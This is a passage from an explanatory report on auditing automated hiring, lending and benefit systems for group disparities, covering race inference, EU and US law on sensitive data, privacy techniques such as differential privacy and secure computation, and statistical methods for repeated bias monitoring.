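Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, measured the width of such ranges in 25,000 simulated cases. In each case, a company knew two facts about its customers, and a public dataset linked one of them to a protected group. The range always contained the true value, but for the difference between two groups' rates, it was 57 percentage points wide on average. For the ratio of the rates, the average width was 1.8, and a range that wide can include both severe disadvantage and clear advantage.

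Ramineni and colleagues suggest using the average of all the possible values as an estimate, which they report is close to the truth, but this holds only across the whole set of simulations, where errors in opposite directions cancel. In individual cases the estimated difference was typically about 15 points off, more than most of the disparities an auditor would be looking for. The simulated populations were random and had only three yes-or-no characteristics, so real ranges could be wider or narrower.

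Even a wide range of possible disparities can be enough to establish that a system fails a specific test. In a well-known income dataset, every possible ratio between the sexes was below 0.8, so an auditor could have reported a failure of the four-fifths rule without knowing anyone's sex.

Readers of an audit also need to know how much demographic data is missing. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) proposes nine disclosures, including how many people's group is unknown, whether some groups are missing more labels than others, the results for combinations such as race and sex, and which subgroup fares worst. New York City's law on automated hiring tools already requires published audits to report how many people's group is unknown. The city's rules also let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and Tomar wants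 auditors to disclose when they do this.

Tomar tested how missing group labels affect an automated audit that chooses among several ways of reducing bias in a model. Hiding some or all of the labels changed the audit's choice 37% of the time, while rerunning it with all the labels and a different random seed changed the choice 54% of the time. The audit's recommendations were therefore unstable even with complete labels. Tomar hid the labels only from the methods for reducing bias and used all of them to measure the results, so the experiments don't show how well an auditor can measure a gap when labels are missing.

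### Whether to infer race at all

Some people object to inferring race no matter how accurate the method is. A person who leaves a question about race blank has chosen not to answer, and assigning a proxy label overrides that choice. The person usually never learns of the label and so cannot correct it.

A lender that can estimate which customers are Black in order to check its approvals could also use the estimates to avoid those customers. Such estimates are becoming easier to make. BISG needs detailed census tables, which few countries publish, but Chasalow and colleagues replaced the surname tables with lists of typical surnames written by a language model. In Florida, a few hundred names per group gave almost the full benefit. The researchers also used their method to distinguish Chinese from Japanese residents in the 1900 American census, and to infer the religious sect of voters in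 Lebanon, which has fought a civil war along sectarian lines. They present the method as a way to study disparities in more places, and it is, but someone could also use it to persecute a minority.

Racial categories fit many people badly. "Asian" combines people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino descent, so a disparity affecting only one of these groups may disappear in the average. Wang and colleagues note that Buolamwini and Gebru classified faces by skin type partly because racial categories change over time and from place to place. Skin type is also closer to the likely cause of errors in a system that uses a camera. But a court deciding whether an employer discriminated by race will still need data on race.

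The case for inference is that a lender that may not ask about race, and does not infer it, cannot discover that it rejects Black applicants more often. Poor records can also hide harm. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* describes how badly recorded ethnicity in Scottish health data masked a 68% higher risk from COVID-19 among Gypsy/Travellers. That example supports better records more than it supports inference, since BISG's six broad categories do not include one for Gypsy/Travellers. *IDEAL* describes a New York project to improve health data, whose researchers think inference can reveal groups that existing records miss but do not regard it as a replacement for asking.

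Inferred group membership is easier to misuse when someone attaches the guess to a named person. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers’ compensation claims rates* points out that BISG was never designed to label individual records. The study added up probabilities over all claimants, and reported nothing for American Indian, Alaska Native and multiracial workers because the estimates for them were too weak. An organisation can do the same and then delete the individual probabilities. This removes much of the danger of misuse and makes the strongest case for inference. However, it does not answer the objection about consent, and disparities affecting groups that names identify poorly still go unmeasured.

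A few hundred people per group are enough to detect a large gap, so an organisation may not need to infer group membership. An employer with 50,000 applicants could pick a few thousand at random, ask them which group they belong to, explain why it is asking, keep the answers away from recruiters and follow up with those who do not reply. If most of them answer, the result will probably be more trustworthy than one based on proxy labels for all 50,000. The sample will be too small for a two-point gap or a group that makes up 1% of applicants. Inferring group membership would provide more cases, but it would also introduce a bias that may be as large as the gap.

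## Privacy law and privacy techniques

Nobody can check whether a system treats Black, disabled or Muslim applicants worse without knowing which applicants are Black, disabled or Muslim. Privacy law protects these facts more strictly than almost any others, because people have so often used them to discriminate. European law bans the use of such data, with exceptions. American law has no general ban, but it forbids some organisations from asking for the data.

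### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost anything an organisation can do with personal data, including collecting, storing and analysing it. Article 9 prohibits all of this, with some exceptions, for "special categories" of data: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Sex, age and nationality are not on the list, so Amsterdam could compare applicants by sex and nationality without an exception, but it would have needed one to compare them by ethnicity or disability.

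In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR's Article 9 ban on processing sensitive data also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. For example, a spouse's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. The ban therefore probably also applies to an auditor who infers ethnicity from surnames.

One exception is explicit consent. It suits a volunteer panel better than a job application, because applicants may fear that refusing will count against them, and consent given under pressure is not valid. Another exception covers "substantial public interest", but an organisation can use it only if another law provides for it. Britain has had such a law since 2018. It lets organisations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, as long as they do not use it to make decisions about individuals.

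Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act created a narrower permission. It allowed providers (roughly, vendors) of high-risk AI systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Deployers, the organizations that use these systems, had no such permission, although they often hold the records that would show a disparity.

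The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a on 27 July 2026. The new article extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A city checking a benefits model for ethnic disparities can now rely on Article 4a, as can a chatbot company checking its own system.

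The permission comes with six conditions, and several of them affect how monitoring can work:

| Condition | Consequence for monitoring |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The organisation must try less intrusive tests first |
| Technical limits on re-use, and up-to-date privacy protection | It cannot put the data to other uses, such as marketing |
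| Strict control and documentation of access | Recruiters and caseworkers should not see the data |
| No transfer to other parties, and no access by them | A deployer cannot simply send people's ethnicity to the vendor |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends | Later checks may need new data |
| A written record of why the data were strictly necessary | The organisation has to justify the check in advance |

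The first condition is easier to meet when monitoring live use than when running controlled tests. An employer that wants to know how a CV screener reacts to names can use invented CVs, so it would struggle to show that it needs data on real applicants' ethnicity. It has a much better case if it suspects a disparity that comes from differences in how groups write or which jobs they apply for, because invented CVs cannot reveal such a disparity.

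The ban on access by other parties is a bigger obstacle. A vendor may hold the scores while the employer holds the applicants' ethnicity, and Article 4a does not let the employer simply give the vendor the ethnicity data. The employer can still calculate selection rates itself and send the vendor only the totals. It is less clear whether an outside auditor working on the employer's behalf counts as another party.

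Europe's data protection authorities worried that the extension would go too far. In January 2026 they recommended that such use of sensitive data remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review, and that simplifying the AI Act should not lower the protection of fundamental rights, according to Mondaq. The final text requires strict necessity for both new and existing users. A separate bill to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process at the start of July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

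### The duty to monitor, and when it starts

Article 4a permits organisations to look for bias but does not oblige them to. Its text explicitly rules out any such obligation under the article for deployers and for anyone whose system is not high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must still examine their training and test data for likely biases and keep monitoring the system after launch.

The AI Act's monitoring duty, set out on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* page, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime, so that they can check whether it still complies with the Act. The data may come from deployers or other sources. The article does not mention groups of people or require selection rates by ethnicity. A duty to compare groups has to be inferred from the Act's other rules on bias and accuracy,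 and a provider could argue for doing much less.

The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the main rules first apply. The Omnibus postponed these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit, benefits and the other uses on the high-risk list, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It did not postpone Article 72, but that article has little practical effect until the rules it refers to apply.

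Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring system launched in November 2027 and never significantly redesigned could stay outside the rules indefinitely. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so a city with a welfare model like Amsterdam's could rely on this exemption only until then.

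The technical standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* reports that the EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until the others appear, no official European method for measuring bias gives a provider a presumption of compliance.

The Act also requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is long enough to calculate selection rates but too short to match a hiring score with a new employee's first annual review.

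### Lenders and employers in the United States

American law has nearly opposite rules for lenders and employers on collecting demographic data. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex, but requires them to record race and sex for home loans. It also lets a lender collect this data for a self-test of its own compliance. If the lender corrects any likely violation it finds, the results are privileged, so regulators and opponents in court generally cannot obtain them. Employers, however, may invite applicants to state their race and sex, and federal guidelines expect them to keep records of adverse impact.

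Both kinds of organisation had a strong legal reason to measure disparities while federal agencies enforced disparate-impact rules. In Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give such enforcement the lowest possible priority and to review the underlying regulations. In September 2025 the EEOC instructed its offices to close complaints based solely on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

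The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) followed in lending with a final rule published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The rule removes the "effects test", the lending version of disparate impact. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) describes this rule, and another on small-business lending data, as carrying out executive orders on fair lending. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the bureau had never before said that the Act excludes disparate-impact claims. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

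The change is being challenged in court. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) described a lawsuit in the District of Columbia that seeks to vacate the rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced on 29 October that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association had filed a second suit in Massachusetts. NCLC is among the organisations representing these plaintiffs, so its account of the rule comes from an opponent.

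An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII, as the applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* are doing against a vendor. A law firm writing on Mondaq warns that lenders also remain liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, and advises them not to abandon disparate-impact analysis altogether. These changes do not forbid organisations to measure disparities, but they make federal agencies less likely to ask for the results.

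Acting on the results also carries a legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well enough. The Court held that the city had treated the successful candidates differently because of race, and that fear of a disparate-impact lawsuit could justify this only if the city had strong evidence that it would lose. An employer that discovers a disparity takes less legal risk by looking for a better selection method for future applicants than by changing past results.

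### New York City's audit law

New York City went further than federal law and made employers publish measurements. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since 5 July 2023, forbids employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, and the employer posts a summary online. The law sets no minimum ratio. The city's guidance bars auditors from inferring applicants' race, so if too few applicants state theirs, the employer has to rely on test data, which may come from people unlike its own applicants.

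Few employers have published audits. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues as finding that only 5% of covered employers had posted an audit and that 96% of the published audits reported passing ratios. But the 5% is a share of all the employers checked, not just those the law covered. Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers and found audits from 18 of them, but could not tell how many of the 391 were covered. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. The researchers called the result "null compliance", because a missing audit might mean that the employer broke the law, used no such tool, or decided that its tool did not count.

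The same discretion makes the 96% hard to interpret. An employer whose audit goes badly can stop using the tool, or conclude that a human makes the real decision and publish nothing. The published audits therefore likely show better results than audits of all the tools in use would.

Enforcement has been weak as well. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants seldom know that a tool was involved.

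### Minimum group sizes

Privacy techniques can reduce the privacy risk of measuring disparities, but each protects against a different danger and reduces accuracy. The simplest is to withhold figures for any group below a minimum size, such as 20 people. Without this rule, a company with only two Sikh applicants could disclose both people's results by reporting that every Sikh applicant failed a screening test.

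A minimum also helps inside an organisation, where staff may know enough to recognise someone in a file without names. Suppose a home-rental platform stores each guest's race and number of booking requests and rejections. An employee who knows that a friend made 17 requests and had 3 rejected can find the friend's record. Under *k-anonymity*, the platform makes the records less exact, for example by replacing 17 requests with "15 to 20", until each record looks the same as at least *k* − 1 others.

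That still fails if all the matching records list the same race, because the employee then learns the friend's race without knowing which record is the friend's. A stricter rule, *p-sensitivity*, requires at least *p* different races in each set of matching records, which may mean changing some labels on purpose.

Airbnb, the rental company, uses both rules in Project Lighthouse, which it launched in 2020 with advice from the civil rights group Color Of Change. The project measures whether guests of different races are equally able to book. An outside partner records the race that a host would probably perceive from each guest's first name and profile photograph, without seeing the rest of the account. Airbnb does not ask guests for their race. Perceived race suits this purpose because hosts who discriminate act on it, but it would be a poor measure for studying effects that depend on how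 people identify themselves.

Airbnb reported that in 2021, guests perceived as White succeeded in 94.1% of their attempts to book and guests perceived as Black in 91.4%. The gap is under three percentage points, but guests perceived as Black failed almost one and a half times as often. Detecting it takes about 1,440 attempts per group by the standard sample-size formula. A platform of Airbnb's size has far more, so it can blur individual records and still measure the gap well.

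For statistical reasons, Bommasani and colleagues required at least 30 applicants with race on record, which removed more than half of the positions from their results for Black applicants. A privacy rule with the same minimum would similarly remove small employers and small groups from the published figures, however badly a system treated them.

Minimum group sizes also fail to protect privacy when someone compares two reports. Suppose a company reports that 7 of 20 disabled applicants passed, and a day later that 7 of 21 did. Both groups meet a minimum of 20, but anyone who knows which disabled person applied in between can work out that this person failed.

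### Computing on split or encrypted data

A second danger is that somebody holds records of everyone's race and results in one place. Secure computation avoids this by letting organisations calculate a joint total from data that none of them can read in full.

One version splits each answer into parts. Suppose an employer wants to know how many of its selected applicants belong to group B. Each applicant's answer is 1 for yes or 0 for no. Software on the applicant's own computer splits the answer into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, and sends them to two separate organisations:

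| Selected applicant | Answer | Part sent to the first organisation | Part sent to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 47 | −46 |
| Second | 0 | −12 | 12 |
| Third | 1 | 30 | −29 |
| Total | 2 | 65 | −63 |

The employer tells both organisations whom it selected. Each adds up its own parts for those people and reveals only the sum. Together the sums give 65 − 63 = 2, so two of the three selected applicants belong to group B, and neither organisation has learned which two. Doing the same for all applicants gives the size of the group, and dividing the two totals gives its selection rate. (Real systems draw the parts in a way that makes each one completely uninformative on its own.)

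Encryption can do the same job, because some forms of it let an organisation add up encrypted numbers without decrypting them. One party sends encrypted race labels, the other adds up the labels of the people it selected, and the first decrypts only the total.

In 2024, Badrinarayanan and colleagues described a system that LinkedIn built to check its AI for racial disparities among American members. The system combines guesses about members' race, based on their surnames and locations, with a small survey of members who stated their race. It uses secure two-party computation so that staff testing an AI system do not see any individual member's estimated race, and it adds noise to the results.

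Secure computation keeps the inputs private, but the answer can still reveal them. If the employer asked for a total over a single applicant, the answer would be that applicant's group. The method therefore still needs a minimum group size or added noise, and the two organisations must not secretly combine their parts. Mistakes are also harder to find, because nobody can look up the records behind an odd result, as an analyst could with an ordinary file. LinkedIn's system also has the errors of its race estimates, which encryption does not correct.

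This kind of computation could help with Article 4a's ban on access by other parties, because a vendor could contribute scores and a deployer ethnicity data without either reading the other's data. The regulation requires up-to-date privacy protection but does not settle whether receiving encrypted or split data counts as access, so a cautious company would ask its regulator first.

### Differential privacy and the cost of noise

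Differential privacy deals with what people can work out from the published answer. The organisation adds random noise to each figure, and adds enough of it that the result would be almost as likely if any one person's record were missing:

chance of a given result with the record ≤ e^ε × chance of that result without it

The same limit holds with the two sides exchanged. A smaller value of the privacy parameter, ε (epsilon), gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's record can make any published result at most about 10.5% more likely. In the example with the 21 disabled applicants, this kind of noise would obscure the change from one report to the next, even for someone who knew everything about the other 20.

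The usual way to achieve this for a count is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away on both sides. Its size depends only on ε:

standard deviation of the noise = √2 ÷ ε

With ε = 0.1 that is about 14 people, whether the group has a hundred members or a million. A selection rate divides the count by the size of the group, so the same noise does far more damage in a small one. For a group with a true selection rate of 50%, and assuming that its size is already public, the typical errors are:

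| Group size | From sampling | From noise | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 14.1 points | 15.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1.4 points | 2.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.14 points | 0.52 points |
| 100,000 | 0.16 points | 0.014 points | 0.16 points |

In a group of 100, the noise is almost three times as large as the sampling error. The two are equal at about 800 people, and at 100,000 the noise makes practically no difference.

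The noise added for differential privacy can hide a disparity affecting a small group. In the Barcelona audit, analysts had shortlisted non-binary candidates in 10 of 285 cases, compared with the 34 expected at the men's rate. With ε = 0.1, the published count would fall between −20 and 40 about 95% of the time. A reader could not tell 10 from 34, even though this was the widest gap in the audit.

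Noise also changes how many cases a test needs. Adding it to the formula for statistical power gives roughly these numbers for an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

| True rates | Cases per group without noise | Cases per group with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 50% | 385 | 785 |
| 50% and 52% | 9,800 | 10,500 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 69,000 |

With the noise, detecting a ten-point gap takes about twice as many cases, because the original sample was small. A two-point gap already needs so many cases that the noise adds only about 8%. The rare harm in the last row takes almost three times as many, even though the groups are large. With 23,500 cases each, the groups would differ by only about two dozen harmful answers, and noise of 14 on each count can easily hide that difference. The noise is harmless only if the number of harmful answers is large as well as the group.

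An organisation can choose a weaker privacy setting. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 people, or 1.4 percentage points in a group of 100, but one person's record can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely. Whether that is acceptable is a judgement that depends on how much harm a disclosure would do and how much an outsider could learn from other sources.

Repeated publication makes the choice harder, because the privacy losses add up. If the same chatbot users appear in twelve monthly reports, each with ε = 0.1, simply adding the losses gives a guarantee of only ε = 1.2 for the year. Keeping the yearly total at 0.1 would mean giving each report a twelfth of that, which would raise the standard deviation of the noise in each count to about 170. An employer whose applicants each appear in only one month does not have this problem. Splitting one report into many tables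 has the same effect if each person appears in several of them, so a company that publishes results by sex, by race and by age has to divide its total ε among the three tables.

### Summaries in place of chats

Counts and rates are of little use for finding out what people discuss with a chatbot, so someone has to read the chats, which may mention an illness, a divorce or a crime. In their review of monitoring, Rao and colleagues record privacy as a barrier, since workshop participants asked how to review system logs while preserving it. Rao and colleagues also note that removing names may not be enough, because times and details of activity can identify a user.

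Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described one response in December 2024, a system called Clio. A language model reads each conversation and notes features such as the topic and the language. Software then groups conversations with similar features, and a model instructed to leave out private details writes a title and a short description for each group. Clio discards groups that contain too few users or conversations, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify someone. Analysts see the descriptions, not the conversations. Anthropic applied Clio to a million chats. In a separate test on artificial chats whose topics Anthropic already knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

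A tool like this can find a problem that nobody thought to test for. For example, if people writing in one language kept asking the chatbot to correct itself, the tool might group those conversations together. Language is visible in the chat, so comparing users by language doesn't require asking them sensitive questions. Comparing them by race or religion would still require another source of information, such as the assigned names in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT.

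Clio offers a weaker kind of protection than differential privacy because it depends on models following instructions and on other models detecting failures. No formula limits what a description could reveal. Clio's minimum cluster sizes also exclude unusual conversations, which may include the rare harms that matter most to a small group. Rao and colleagues quote Clio's developers on this "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". A company could lower the minimum for a safety investigation, but its staff would then see more detailed information about smaller groups of people. Rao and colleagues also report the developers' caution that patterns found with Clio may not hold for other AI systems.

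### Whether to collect sensitive data at all

The strongest objection to collecting sensitive data is that data official bodies collected for ordinary administrative reasons has been used to harm people. Before the Second World War, the Netherlands kept a thorough population register that included religion. The German occupiers used it to find Jews, though the officials who built it had no such purpose. More recently, the Dutch tax authority held data on the dual nationality of parents who claimed childcare benefits, and used nationality to look for fraud. In 2021, the country's data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory processing.

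Privacy techniques partly address this problem. A database that exists only as split or encrypted parts is much harder to misuse than a complete register. But a government can order the holders to combine the parts, and an organisation that keeps the raw data and adds noise only when it publishes can still leak the complete file. People can't change their ethnicity or medical history after a leak, as they could a password. Deleting the data is the safest option, which is a good reason for Article 4a's deletion rule even though it makes comparisons over long periods harder.

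However, a system is not neutral just because its operator lacks sensitive data. Amsterdam's developers left nationality out of the model, and pymetrics judged people by how they played games, yet both systems produced gaps between groups. Without the sensitive data, those gaps would have been just as wide, but nobody could have measured them. A lack of data also tends to favour whoever runs the system, because an applicant who suspects discrimination needs group data to prove it, and the company can often reply that no such data exist.

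A more practical objection is that organisations may collect the data and then do nothing with it, exposing people to the risk of disclosure without any benefit. This is a fair criticism of much voluntary monitoring and of Local Law 144, which lets an employer publish a poor impact ratio and keep using the tool. The objection supports requiring organisations that collect the data to investigate any disparities they find, rather than leaving disparities unmeasured.

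The case for collecting sensitive personal data is good for a system that decides who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, because the stakes are high and a sample of a few thousand people can reveal a large gap between groups. The case is much weaker for a general chatbot, because its developer can use invented names and real messages to answer many of the same questions without recording anyone's religion or health.

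When collection is optional, employers that expect a bad result have the most reason to refuse. Employers could refuse to let pymetrics ask about race, which is partly why most of its applicants had no race on record. For most deployers, neither Article 4a nor current American federal policy provides much reason to agree to collection.

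## Repeated testing, thresholds and alarms

An organisation that keeps the right records and knows the group membership of enough people can compare selection rates every week. The tests described so far don't suit weekly comparisons because they assume that someone collects a set of cases and tests it once.

If a system treats two groups equally, a test at the usual 5% level still gives a false alarm one time in twenty. Over 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

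1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 93%

An employer that checks 20 subgroups every week runs 1,040 tests a year and should expect about 52 false alarms. Staff who investigate a baseless alarm every week will probably stop taking alarms seriously.

Testing all the data collected so far, rather than each week's data separately, makes false alarms less likely. Successive tests then share most of their data, so the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 tests falls to about one in three. But that chance keeps rising for as long as the testing continues. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish a monitor that is probably right at any given moment from one that is probably right at every moment. If the first kind runs for ever, it will almost surely be wrong at some point.

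### Corrections for many tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 52 weekly tests, each has a significance level of about 0.1%, and z must reach about 3.3 instead of 1.96. The chance of any false alarm during the year is then at most 5%, even if the tests overlap. However, each test becomes less sensitive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 40% and 50% in a given week, the employer needs about 840 applicants per group instead of 385. With 1,040 tests, twenty times as many, it needs about 1,180, only about 40% more than with 52.

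An employer that plans to monitor indefinitely has no fixed number of tests to divide the significance level by. It could instead halve the level each time, using 2.5% for the first test and 1.25% for the second, so that the levels never add up to more than 5%. But by the tenth test the level is about 0.005%, and only a very large gap or a very large sample would set off an alarm.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict goal, which is to limit the expected share of alarms that are false. The method uses p-values. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit, as in this invented check of ten subgroups:

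| Rank | p-value | Limit (rank ÷ 10 × 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| 7 to 10 | above 20% | 3.5% to 5.0% |

The analyst finds the last row in which the p-value is within its limit, here the fourth, and flags the subgroups in that row and every row above it. The analyst would have flagged six subgroups without correction and only one with Bonferroni. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the flags will be false. The pymetrics study used a correction with the same aim when it tested hundreds of positions.

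This method suits a screening exercise in which someone will follow up every flag. It corrects for testing many groups at once, but not for repeating the tests every week. If there are no real disparities, each use has up to a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, so an employer that applies the method every week again has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm over the year.

### Betting against equal treatment

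A sequential test stays valid when someone checks the results repeatedly as data arrive. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, explain theirs as a game. An imaginary sceptic starts with $1 and bets on a series of pairs, each with one applicant from group A and one from group B:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × (A's result − B's result))

A result is 1 if the system selects the applicant and 0 otherwise. With a stake of 0.2, the sceptic gains 20% when the system selects only the applicant from A, loses 20% when it selects only the applicant from B, and otherwise breaks even. The sceptic must choose each stake before seeing the pair. If the groups' true selection rates are equal, the sceptic makes no money on average, whatever the stakes, and the chance that the sceptic's dollar ever grows to $20 is at most one in twenty. The auditor can therefore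 check the sceptic's money after every pair, raise an alarm if it reaches $20, and keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

Suppose the true rates are 50% for A and 40% for B. The system then selects only the applicant from A in 30% of pairs and only the one from B in 20%. The best stake for these rates is 0.2, which makes the sceptic's wealth grow by about 1% per pair. At that rate, $1 becomes $20 after roughly 300 pairs on average, though some audits would finish within 100 pairs and others would take more than 700.

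That average compares well with the 385 applicants per group that a one-off test needs, but it makes the method look better than it is, because this sceptic knew the size and direction of the gap beforehand. Chugg and colleagues' sceptic starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it after each result, so it takes longer to detect a gap. Halving the gap slightly more than quadruples the expected wait.

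The researchers compared their betting test with two ways of repeating an ordinary test, using data on credit defaults, incomes and health insurance. Repeating the ordinary test without correction sometimes found a real disparity sooner, but with a very high false-alarm rate. Halving the significance level each time was usually slower than betting. In another experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. All the methods took longer to raise an alarm, but only the betting test kept false alarms within its stated limit. It can still miss a temporary disparity.

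### Intervals that hold at every moment

A confidence sequence estimates the size of a gap, which an alarm does not. It gives a range for the gap at every moment, with a chance of, for example, 95% that all the ranges contain the true gap. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors that can recalculate such a range after every event.

The stronger guarantee makes the range wider. After 10,000 decisions per group, the researchers' formulas give a margin of about 2.7 percentage points either way for a range that is reliable only at that moment, and 6.2 points for one that is reliable at every moment. The usual approximation gives 1.4 points when selection rates are near 50%. The researchers' formulas give wider margins because they make no assumption about the rates and hold for samples of any size. Someone who will look only once does not need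 the range that is reliable at every moment.

Incomplete information limits these monitors much more than computing time does. In simulations of lending and college admissions, they took 13 to 54 microseconds per update on an old laptop. In a harder version of the lending example, the monitor received applicants' groups and the bank's decisions but not the applicants' credit scores, and it relied on an assumption about how long past events could affect later ones. Under a cautious assumption, it would have needed about a trillion observations to narrow the margin on the difference in approval rates to ten percentage points. The researchers expect tighter assumptions and more direct estimates to help a great deal, so this number mostly reflects how little information the monitor had about the system.

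### Running-sum charts

Averages over all the data since launch react slowly to change. If a system has treated two groups equally for three years, a new gap will barely move the average at first. Factories have long used a running-sum chart, or CUSUM, to notice small lasting changes in a production process, and it works for selection rates too:

running sum = max(0, previous sum + excess − allowance)

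The excess is how far this week's gap exceeds its normal level. The allowance is a small amount that the chart subtracts each week so that ordinary variation does not build up. The sum never falls below zero, so earlier good results cannot offset a later problem.

In an invented example, an employer receives 5,000 applications a week from each group and selects about half. The gap is normally two percentage points, and chance moves it by about one point from week to week. The employer sets the allowance at 0.5 points and the alarm limit at 5:

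| Week | Gap | Excess | Excess − allowance | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 5.6 (alarm) |

No single week would have been significant, since the excess never reached 1.96 points. The chart raises the alarm because five moderately bad weeks in a row are unlikely to be luck.

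The allowance determines which changes the chart is best at finding. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends half the size of the shift one wants to detect, which gives the shortest average wait for a given rate of false alarms. The employer's chart is therefore best at finding a lasting increase of one point. JMP, a maker of statistical software, gives the average number of samples before an alarm for a chart with these settings, and for one that judges each sample separately:

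| True shift, in standard deviations | Separate samples | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

With weekly samples, the running-sum chart gives a false alarm about once every nine years and takes about ten weeks to detect a one-point increase. It performs slightly worse than the other chart on sudden, large changes. Its guarantee is weaker than the betting test's because it limits how often false alarms occur on average, not the chance that one ever occurs. An employer running a separate chart for each of 20 subgroups would get a false alarm about every 23 weeks.

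Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tried a running-sum monitor on 21 model-dataset combinations in eight evaluations covering criminal justice, lending, health care and education. Narla first adjusted each model's decision thresholds to narrow the gap in selection rates, then simulated the gap gradually returning 60% of the way to its original size. The monitor added up any amount by which the gap exceeded 10 percentage points, less an allowance of one point, and raised an alarm when the sum passed 10.

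The monitor flagged nine of the 21 within two steps, because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below 10 points. It flagged five others seven or eight steps into the simulated shift and never flagged the remaining seven. In one of those seven, the gap peaked near 13 points but did not stay high long enough to trigger an alarm. All five late alarms came from the same law-school data, and Narla fixed the size of each shift in advance. The experiment therefore illustrates how the monitor behaves but cannot show how often it would be wrong in real use.

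### Models that keep changing

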